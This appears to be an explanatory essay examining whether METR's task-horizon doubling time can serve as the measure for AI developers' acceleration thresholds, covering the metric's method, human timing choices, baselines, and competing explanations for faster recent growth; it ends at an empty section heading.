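# Task-horizon doubling time as a measure of when AI is speeding up AI research

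## What an acceleration threshold needs to measure, and what a time horizon is

The time horizon measures how capable AI agents are, expressed in human working time. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code and editing files. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has published time horizons for leading models since. Roughly speaking, a model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially, so its growth is usually summarised as a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double.

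Several AI developers have promised stronger safeguards for when AI speeds up AI research. These promises are acceleration thresholds, meaning that they take effect when AI progress runs a stated number of times faster than a reference rate. To keep such a promise, a developer has to know how fast AI progress is running, and there is no standard measure of that. The task-horizon doubling time is an obvious candidate because it is public, covers models back to 2019, and is already a rate, but it is unclear whether a shorter doubling time shows that research has sped up.

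### Why developers tie safeguards to research speed

Safety work takes calendar time. A single time horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and new security or monitoring systems can take far longer to build. If AI takes over much of the research, new models could arrive faster while safety work takes as long as before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, warns that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI itself, might emerge faster than current oversight can identify and mitigate them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses more on theft. Someone who stole a model that speeds up research could use it to develop stronger ones, and society would find it harder to adapt.

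A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold when it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A model crosses Google's threshold when its use in AI development results in AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

The consequences of reaching a threshold differ by company. OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. Google lets development continue but recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also requires a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude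 models, set its own threshold at twice the earlier speed.

Both frameworks also have a threshold based on what a model can do, regardless of how fast research is progressing. OpenAI's Critical level can also be met by a superhuman research-scientist agent, and Google has a further level for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost. OpenAI's lower level, High, requires a model to help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

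OpenAI's wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced its framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) rated the new model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and announced its release, with stronger protections, on the same day. So a Critical rating does not by itself prevent a model's release.

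### What "twice as fast" requires

Suppose a developer announces that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. To check this, an outsider would need a measure of progress, a baseline period for comparison, and some reason to attribute the change to AI rather than to more computing power or staff.

Most benchmarks are poor measures of how fast AI is progressing. A benchmark score ranks models, but a rise from 40% to 50% and a later rise from 80% to 90% may not represent equal progress, so points gained per month don't measure speed. Scores also cannot exceed 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, observed that models saturate individual benchmarks increasingly quickly, which leaves no common scale for comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

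OpenAI's "generational improvement" has the same problem. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that the company gives no operational definition of the term, no way to equate one release with another and no figure for "several months". This seems right. OpenAI's one worked example is a step like that from o1 to o3 compressed into four weeks, which isn't enough to tell whether the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was half a generation, one or two.

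The choice of baseline period can determine how much acceleration a developer finds. OpenAI names 2024, while Google refers to historical rates without naming years. If progress was already speeding up across the possible baseline years, a developer that uses an early baseline will find a larger acceleration today than one that uses a later baseline, even with the same data.

Attributing a speed-up to AI is harder still, but both companies' thresholds require the model itself to cause the faster progress. The cause matters because a speed-up from AI can feed on itself, with each better model helping to build the next, while one from spending or hiring ends when the money or the people run out. OpenAI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for what its Critical threshold describes. One could still argue for dropping the causal requirement, since evaluators who can't keep up with new models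 are in trouble whatever the reason.

Progress can also accelerate without AI doing any of the research. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found a clear acceleration in several capability measures around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method is enough to explain that acceleration. Epoch AI added that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks where correctness is hard to verify. METR's original tasks all have automatic scoring, so they are the kind of task on which reinforcement learning (training by reward) works best.

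The opposite error is also possible. If a developer's computing power grew more slowly than before while AI did more of the research, the two changes could cancel out and the rate of progress would look steady.

### What a time horizon is

One of METR's tasks asks for a Python script that converts data in JSON, a common text format, from one layout to another. Whoever does the task has to infer the conversion rules from example files. The task's length is the time it takes a skilled human, which is 56 minutes. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of 56 minutes, METR predicts that it will complete tasks of this length half the time. METR bases this prediction on a curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80% success, and for any given model it is several times shorter than the 50%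 horizon.

METR bases the length of most tasks on human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people it hires. The length is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took.

The hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, not the time the agent spends working. People often take the horizon for the length of time an agent can work unattended, a reading METR explicitly rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon might well finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

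A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. An agent that solves a thousand separate one-hour maths problems has done a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. In January 2026, METR published a separate note by Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, answering misinterpretations of the metric.

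Succeeding "half the time" on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks the agent always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks on which its results vary. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The hours in a time horizon also depend on who was timed and on which tasks. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people timed started without background knowledge, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon is therefore very different from a day of an experienced engineer's normal work.

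### Doubling times and multipliers

Researchers estimate the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. METR's original estimate of about seven months implies growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. One of the faster estimates since then, 3.6 months, implies a factor of about 10.

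The acceleration multiplier is the present rate of progress divided by the reference rate. Progress here is measured in doublings, so the multiplier is the old doubling time divided by the new one, which is 7 / 3.6, or about 1.9. In seven months the horizon used to double once, and at the new rate it doubles nearly twice. Dividing the yearly growth factors instead (10 / 3.3) would overstate the speedup as threefold.

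The multiplier depends on the choice of baseline. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, but 143 days when they used only models from 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, gives a multiplier of 1.9 against the longer period and 1.3 against 2024 alone.

Measured by time horizons, OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up looks rather extreme compared with a twofold one. Five times the 2024 rate would mean a doubling about every 29 days. Over a full year, this would take a model from a one-hour horizon to one of roughly three and a half working years. However, OpenAI did not define its threshold by time horizons, and it requires only several months at that pace.

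### Level tests and rate tests

A safety commitment could use time horizons in a level test, which checks whether the horizon has reached some length, such as 40 hours. It could instead use a rate test, which checks whether the doubling time has fallen, for instance to half of what it was.

If the horizon grows as a steady exponential, it will eventually pass every level test but never a rate test. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching 40 hours from there takes about 4.4 doublings, or 31 months at seven months each. The horizon would then cross the 40-hour line in late 2027 with research going no faster than in 2019. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same crossing takes 16 months. So the crossing alone shows only that agents have become more capable. Its date indicates speed only when compared with the date the old trend implied, and that comparison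 is a rate test.

The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's threshold proposes replacing the rate test with a level test. OpenAI should halt when the 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, exceeds two months (334 hours, by METR's convention of 167 working hours to the month). A level test needs no baseline period or account of causes, and it can be applied to a single model. It suits a developer worried about agents that can do months of research on their own. If the worry is instead that models will improve faster than people can check them, a level test could trigger years too early or too late.

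Measurement error affects the two tests differently. If METR's human times were all ten times too long, because a well-informed expert would have needed a tenth of the time, every horizon would also be ten times too long, but the doubling time would not change. The level test would trigger about 23 months early at a seven-month doubling time. This is one reason Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any single model. But the slope is also wrong if the size of the error varies with task length, for example if human times are about right for short tasks and much too long for long ones.

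The drawback of the rate test is that it detects a change late. If the doubling time dropped overnight from 7 months to 3.6, the best model's horizon would be only about a third above the old trend after three months, and about 75% above it after six. The estimate for any one model is uncertain enough that a gap of a third would be hard to see. OpenAI calls its fivefold criterion a lagging indicator.

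### What one doubling is worth

A rate test on the time horizon, unlike a level test, also has to assume that each doubling of the horizon represents the same amount of research progress. Without that assumption, a halved doubling time would not mean that research speed had doubled, even if the baseline were settled and the causes were known.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. The horizon doubled nearly twelve times between GPT-2 and o3, and under the assumption these doublings are all the same size. The early ones concern tasks such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, which mostly test knowledge. The later ones concern whole pieces of work, up to an eight-hour job of making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. It would be a little surprising if going from two seconds to four had taken researchers the same effort as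 going from one hour to two.

Later doublings of the time horizon may take less work than earlier ones. An agent that notices and recovers from its mistakes may complete an eight-hour task almost as well as a four-hour one, in which case the doubling time would shorten even if researchers worked no faster. Later doublings may instead take more work, because long tasks are harder to build and give less feedback to train on. The doubling time could then stay at seven months even if research were getting faster every year.

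## March 2025: six years of models and a seven-month doubling time

The seven-month figure comes from a paper that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025. They presented a revised version, which adds OpenAI's o3, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. The paper measures what AI agents can do but not how fast anyone does research, so linking the doubling time to research speed requires other evidence.

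### Three sources of tasks

The original task suite, which METR later called TH1, has 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The HCAST tasks range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute, to jobs that take up to 30 hours.

Another seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a collection of machine learning engineering problems, each counted as eight hours long. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside the model) and has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible. In another, it has to predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller experiments. Of all the tasks in the suite, these seven most resemble AI research.

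The remaining 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions or SWAA, take a person between one and 30 seconds. A typical task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote SWAA for the paper because GPT-3 had failed everything in HCAST and RE-Bench, so they couldn't use those tasks to measure models from before GPT-4. They had first used only models from 2023 and 2024, which gave a doubling time of about six months. But the 2024 models alone gave about three, and they didn't think an extrapolation from either would be robust. SWAA let them extend the record back to 2019.

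The drawback is that the points for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the only models from before 2023, rest almost entirely on questions that take people seconds, called the SWAA tasks. GPT-2 got 40% of these right, and guessing alone gets about a quarter of the multiple-choice ones. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on every longer task (a safe assumption, given GPT-3's results). A 2019 to 2025 baseline therefore relies on how three old models answered very short questions.

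### How long a task takes a person

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The contractors who attempted the longer tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks with a custom web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt.

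If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, its length is two hours by the geometric mean and two and a half by the ordinary mean. People's times on a task are roughly log-normal, so taking four times as long as usual is about as common as taking a quarter as long, and the geometric mean gives both equal weight. It also predicted the models' performance better than the ordinary mean did. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable baseline.

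RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight hours to score as high as possible. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues left the failures out when calculating task lengths. They argue that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also rewarded people for giving up early on a hard task and moving on to an easier one. But if only the faster people finish a task, their average time will be too short. This matters most for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated both the horizons of strong models and the pace of progress.

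The method also counts an agent's failures against it but not a person's. When Kwa and colleagues measured the contractors the same way as the agents, the human time horizon came out at about 1.5 hours, even though METR was paying for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low, which seems right given the incentives, but it means that a model with an eight-hour horizon is not simply equivalent to a contractor given eight hours.

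Overhead also inflates the human times for some tasks more than others. In a sample of 50 recordings, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The SWAA timings leave out most of this overhead, and it hardly matters on a task of several hours, so it most affects models with horizons of a few minutes, such as GPT-4. If half of a five-minute task is overhead, GPT-4's horizon is one doubling too long, which would make growth look too fast before GPT-4 and too slow after it.

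### From successes to a time horizon

Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log2(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success. Each model has its own fitted *a* and *b*, where *b* is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the odds are even, so the log-odds are zero, log2(*t*) = *a*/*b*, and the 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% time horizon is therefore 2^((*a* − 1.39)/*b*), which is the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.39/*b*).

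The fit gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. HCAST groups its tasks into families, such as making crosswords of various sizes, and an agent that does well on one crossword task will probably do well on the others. Each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Take Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon in the March 2025 version. Its 50% time horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% time horizon about 15 minutes. In base-2 logarithms these are 5.88 and 3.91, which differ by about 1.98. The log-odds fall by 1.39 over that distance, so *b* is 1.39 / 1.98, or 0.70, and *a* is 0.70 × 5.88, or about 4.1. A fall of 0.70 in the log-odds halves the odds, so for this model every doubling of task length halves the odds of success:

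| Human time | Predicted odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Actual success rates fell somewhat more steeply than the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 4% of attempts at the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. The best models almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, whereas the curve gives about 94% at four minutes. An error in the fitting procedure, which METR (2026) corrected in March, had made all the curves slightly too shallow.

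The horizon of any single model is quite uncertain. A later estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same task suite was 56 minutes, with a 95% interval from 28 to 94. The model's horizon also doubled, to nearly two hours, when Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of counting only full successes. They think this overstates what recent models can do, because earning half credit on a task is easier than matching a person half the time.

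### From time horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time comes from the straight-line fit of log horizon against release date, meaning the day the developer first announced the model. With a base-2 logarithm, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope.

Kwa and colleagues fit the line to frontier models, roughly those among the most capable at release. The revised paper has 12 of these and four near-frontier models. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

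As a rough check using only the endpoints, the task horizon doubled nearly 12 times in the 74 months between GPT-2 (February 2019) and o3 (April 2025), or about once every 6.3 months. The regression uses all the frontier models and gives a slightly longer doubling time, which was 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249) in the March 2025 version and 207 days (166 to 240) in the revised version. By January 2026 METR had tested 33 models on the original tasks, 17 of them state of the art, and METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days (162 to 223).

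All three estimates round to six or seven months, and the drop from 212 to 196 days is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence of a speed-up. The estimates also don't show that progress kept a constant speed, because one line fitted to six years of data averages any recent speed-up with the slower years before it. o3 was already above the line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), which Kwa and colleagues took as a hint that the trend since 2024 was faster.

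The width of the interval matters for an acceleration threshold. If a later study found a doubling time of 106 days, half the original estimate, the acceleration multiplier would be 2. But if the true baseline was anywhere between 171 and 249 days, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3, before counting any error in the new figure. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, so it shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the suite. It doesn't cover systematic errors, such as human times that are too long for some kinds of task.

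### Is the growth really exponential?

Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with two alternatives. In a linear trend the horizon gains the same number of minutes every month, and in a hyperbolic one it grows ever faster until it reaches infinity on a definite date. Both fit poorly, while the exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation (an R² of at least 0.96). The doubling time was 204 days for the 80% time horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

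A good exponential fit means a constant doubling time describes the growth of the horizon between 2019 and 2025 fairly well. It rules out a dramatic acceleration, such as hyperbolic growth, but not a modest one. Kwa and colleagues did not fit more flexible curves because 12 data points are too few to support them, and they left a formal test for a change of slope around 2024 to future work.

### The same method on SWE-bench Verified

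To test whether the trend was specific to METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects such as django and matplotlib. Using published results for six models, they again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of about 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 104 days in the first version of the paper and 143 days in the revised one.

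METR suspects that much of the difference comes from the human times, which for SWE-bench Verified are estimates rather than timed attempts. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and sorted it into a range such as under 15 minutes or one to four hours. METR's contractors, who had no such preparation, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues from the shortest range. The geometric mean of those times is about 33 minutes, while the analysis had assumed 3.9. On two issues from the one-to-four-hour range, the contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

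So compared with contractors' times, the estimates are about eight times too short for easy issues and about right for hard ones. That shortens the horizons of weak models, which mostly solve easy issues, and makes the trend steeper. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, released nine months later, the figures were 39 and 51 minutes. Between these two models, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and nearly six times on SWE-bench Verified.

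This seems to me the most important result in the paper for anyone who wants to use doubling times in a safety commitment.

For the same models over the same months, one way of timing people makes progress look more than twice as fast as the other does. A developer that changed how it timed people between two measurements could therefore find a twofold acceleration even if its research had not changed.

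### Contractors and maintainers

The contractors' times may not be the right ones to use, though. Kwa and colleagues also tested three models on a handful of real issues from METR's own code, on which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One was an error caused by a missing folder, which a maintainer fixed in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. Maintainers graded all the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's work.

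The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. The simplest issue for a maintainer, adding comments to ten files, took the maintainer under five minutes. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed in about 30 attempts. On issues like these, a one-hour time horizon corresponds to roughly 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work.

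Researchers at an AI company know their own code, so they are more like maintainers than contractors. If contractors were slower than maintainers by the same factor at every task length, the choice between them wouldn't affect the doubling time. But in METR's four comparisons, contractors were 14 to 19 times slower on the five-minute issues and only about 5.5 times slower on a 20-minute one, where the contractor's solution also needed more work. That is far too little data to settle whether the gap shrinks as tasks get longer. If it does, horizons grow faster in maintainer time than in contractor time, and part of the 70-day figure reflects a real difference between the two kinds of human time, not just bad estimates.

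### Messier tasks

Every task in the suite has automatic scoring, almost none penalizes a single mistake, and none involves working with other agents. Real research is usually messier, so Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes on its own, whether the agent can waste a limited resource, and whether it has any way to check its answer. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16.

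The models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of similar length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But the models improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves of the suite.

This is decent evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks, but much weaker evidence that it extends to research. No task in the suite scored above 8, while the paper's estimate for writing a good research paper is between 9 and 15.

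### What the authors claimed

In its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR was fairly confident only that the horizon doubles one to four times a year. The corresponding range of doubling times, 3 to 12 months, is much wider than the statistical interval and includes even the 3.6-month estimate of late 2026.

The paper extrapolates the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 170 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, or 7.4 doublings. At 212 days each, the doublings would take about 4.3 years, which gives the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring that date forward by about two and a half years. The forecast applies to software tasks like those in the suite, and the paper does not rule out much slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. Kwa, writing for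 METR (2026), still stood by the core results but thought that many readers overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

The authors pointed to better reasoning, better tool use and a greater ability to recover from mistakes as reasons for the trend. In a sample of failed runs they read, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. These explanations cover why newer agents complete longer tasks, but not how much research it took to build those agents or who did it.

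Growing inputs are another possible explanation. Kwa and colleagues noted that the computing power used to train the leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, which is about 13 doublings, while the time horizon had doubled nearly 12 times. The match may be a coincidence, but rising spending could have kept the horizon growing steadily for six years with AI contributing little to the research. Kwa and colleagues treated AI's contribution as mostly still to come. They expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and thought it would steepen the trend.

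The trend might also steepen for a reason unrelated to research speed. An AI that could do every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this argument in the comments on METR's post on the forum LessWrong, and suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. Starting from seven months, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 70 months. If each doubling took 20% less time, they would fit into 35 months. Kwa basically agreed with the reasoning, but replied that the data couldn't distinguish 10% from 20%, and that such a forecast was too speculative for an academic paper.

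Other readers objected that the argument depends on how one defines the length of a very long task. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but calling it a seven-year task ignores everyone who tried and failed. Kokotajlo became less convinced by the argument from definition and more interested in the intuition that going from one-year to ten-year tasks is easier than going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks.

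The same comments contain an early version of the dispute over how much AI speeds up research. One reader had heard from research engineers that AI assistants already made them three times as fast, and argued that the trend line must therefore include the effect. The reply was that AI assistance had sped up AI progress by only a few per cent, too little to see in the data. Others pointed out that a threefold speed-up in coding would speed up progress much less overall, because researchers do more than write code and about half of progress comes from computing power. The first reader agreed that the figure applied only to coding, and asked one of the engineers again. The engineer confirmed the threefold speed-up, but now spent the time saved waiting for experiments to run.

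## 2025: faster estimates from recent models, and their use in risk reports

METR's 196-day doubling time is based on models released since 2019. Using the same tasks and method, METR estimated 165 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 129 to 211) and 109 days for those released since 2024.

Others had already noticed that recent models were improving faster. Kwa and colleagues' original paper reported a faster trend for 2024 and 2025, but they had fitted it to only six models and trusted it much less than the long-run trend. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a year-by-year estimate in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The table gives the acceleration multiplier that each estimate implies.

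| Estimate | Recent period | Long-run doubling time | Recent doubling time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, first version | 2024 | 212 days | 104 days | 2.0 |
| Kwa and colleagues, revised version | 2024 | 207 days | 143 days | 1.4 |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 210 days | 185 days | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | 210 days | 135 days | 1.6 |
| METR | since 2023 | 196 days | 165 days | 1.2 |
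| METR | since 2024 | 196 days | 109 days | 1.8 |

The multipliers range from 1.1 to 2.0, even though they all come from METR's tasks and largely from the same models. Even the multiplier of 1.8 depends on a baseline that includes the fast years. The horizon doubled about every 216 days from GPT-2 in February 2019 to a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Against that baseline, a doubling time of 109 days gives a multiplier of 2.0, enough to meet a twofold acceleration threshold.

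The measured rate of progress had nearly doubled before anyone had shown that AI was speeding up AI research. METR noted in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that AI capabilities may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend. But it also described its trial with experienced software developers, who took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools.

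### Where the fast period starts

Measuring from 2024 gives a shorter doubling time than measuring from 2023 because it leaves out most of a slow stretch. The horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, a rate of one doubling every 18 months. It then doubled five times in about 18 months, or once every 113 days, reaching 4 hours 49 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

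Some of the later growth was probably models catching up with the long-run trend. In a September 2025 interview, which Filan (2026) published as *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein counted back from a two-hour horizon at seven months per doubling and got about 30 minutes for spring 2024, three times GPT-4o's actual horizon. If models had fallen that far behind, their horizons had to grow faster than the trend to return to it.

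There is still a case for the shorter window. One researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), distrusted the pre-2024 figures because very short tasks are hard to time accurately. The researcher planned on a doubling every four months and thought a 40-hour horizon, which METR had listed as an important benchmark, might be five doublings away.

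Splitting the data by year makes the answer even less robust, because it then depends heavily on which date is used for OpenAI's o3. Greenblatt used public release dates, which put o3 in April 2025. The horizon rose from 8.5 minutes in November 2023 to 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling every 180 days. It then reached 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling every 135 days. These doubling times, calculated from the endpoints, are close to Greenblatt's figures for the two years.

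However, OpenAI first announced o3 in December 2024. If that version was as capable as the one released in April 2025, the horizon doubled every 119 days up to the announcement, then only about every 400 days until GPT-5. The same measurements would then show that growth was fast in 2024 and very slow in 2025.

### Explanations that don't involve faster research

The leading explanation is reinforcement learning, which developers began using much more around 2024 on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a programming problem many times, software tests each result, and training makes the behaviour that led to the successful attempts more likely. This teaches the model to keep working through a task and fix its mistakes, which METR's longer tasks also require.

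Kwa and colleagues considered two explanations for the faster growth. It might be a one-time boost from easy improvements, after which horizon growth would return to its old pace. Or this kind of training might lengthen horizons more efficiently than the older method of training on ever more text, in which case the faster pace could last. They thought a lasting increase was more likely.

Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump at o3. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every 197 days, close to the long-run average. But at 196 days per doubling, the horizon would have doubled 2.9 times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, and it doubled five times. A one-time gain would have to account for the other 2.1 doublings, which is more than a fourfold increase in the horizon, and o3 alone can't explain all of that.

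Early in 2026, one forecaster argued that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold, but that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. As a hypothetical example, if reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training compute, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. If it already uses half, doing ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times larger. Once its share is that large, reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than total computing power.

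The forecaster expected the slowdown to begin in 2026 and the seven-month doubling time to return by 2027. Even then, models would have horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, because horizons would have doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years.

The slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to April, gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days. In January it was 131 days, on a newer task suite that gave faster growth than the original. This is weak evidence, since a few more months of data can hardly change a trend fitted to three years. But METR's November estimate of 3.6 months, from a still newer suite, is about as fast as the rate that was forecast to be temporary. The slowdown could still come in 2027, though the forecast's timing looks too early.

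A third possibility is faster-than-exponential growth, which Kokotajlo had argued for. AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote, included a graph of such a curve. In *tdko's shortform*, the forum user tdko pointed out that the curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. One of the forecasters behind the curve replied that it was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's faster-than-exponential paths.

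The reply is fair, but the published curve still proved too high. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding model of November 2025, had an 80% horizon of only about 30 minutes. Some forecasters still consider milder versions of the idea possible. Greenblatt expected doublings about every 170 days over the following two years, and gave a 10% to 15% chance that this kind of growth would make doublings twice as fast, on average, before models reached one-month tasks at 80% reliability. He put Kokotajlo's estimate of that chance at about 35%.

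AI doing more of the research would also produce ever shorter doubling times, so the shape of the curve alone isn't enough to distinguish the two causes. But AI-driven research is an unlikely explanation for 2024 and 2025, because the models were still too weak. Greenblatt expected automation to speed up AI research substantially at one-month horizons, and Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation at tens of hours. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours.

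### How much could be chance

With so few models, the estimated rate can depend heavily on the last one tested. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of each other, about three and a half months after GPT-5. The horizon was doubling every 430 days if measured from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but every 101 days if measured from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

METR tested many more models during 2025 and still got a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, close to the 104 days in the first version of the paper. If the fast trend were only noise, the extra data should have pulled the estimate back towards seven months, which mostly didn't happen. However, METR published no uncertainty interval for the 109-day figure, and any peculiarities of the tasks would affect the new models' results too, since they were tested on the same tasks. Researchers tested the change of slope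 more formally in 2026.

Another year of data would separate some of these explanations better than others. Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. A year later, the horizon would be about 17 hours if the doubling time returned to 196 days, 49 hours if it stayed at 109 days, and 71 hours if it started at 109 days and each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours, so it would be very hard to tell 49 hours from 71. METR also changed its task suite in January 2026, which makes later horizons hard to compare with these figures.

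### The trend in METR's risk reports

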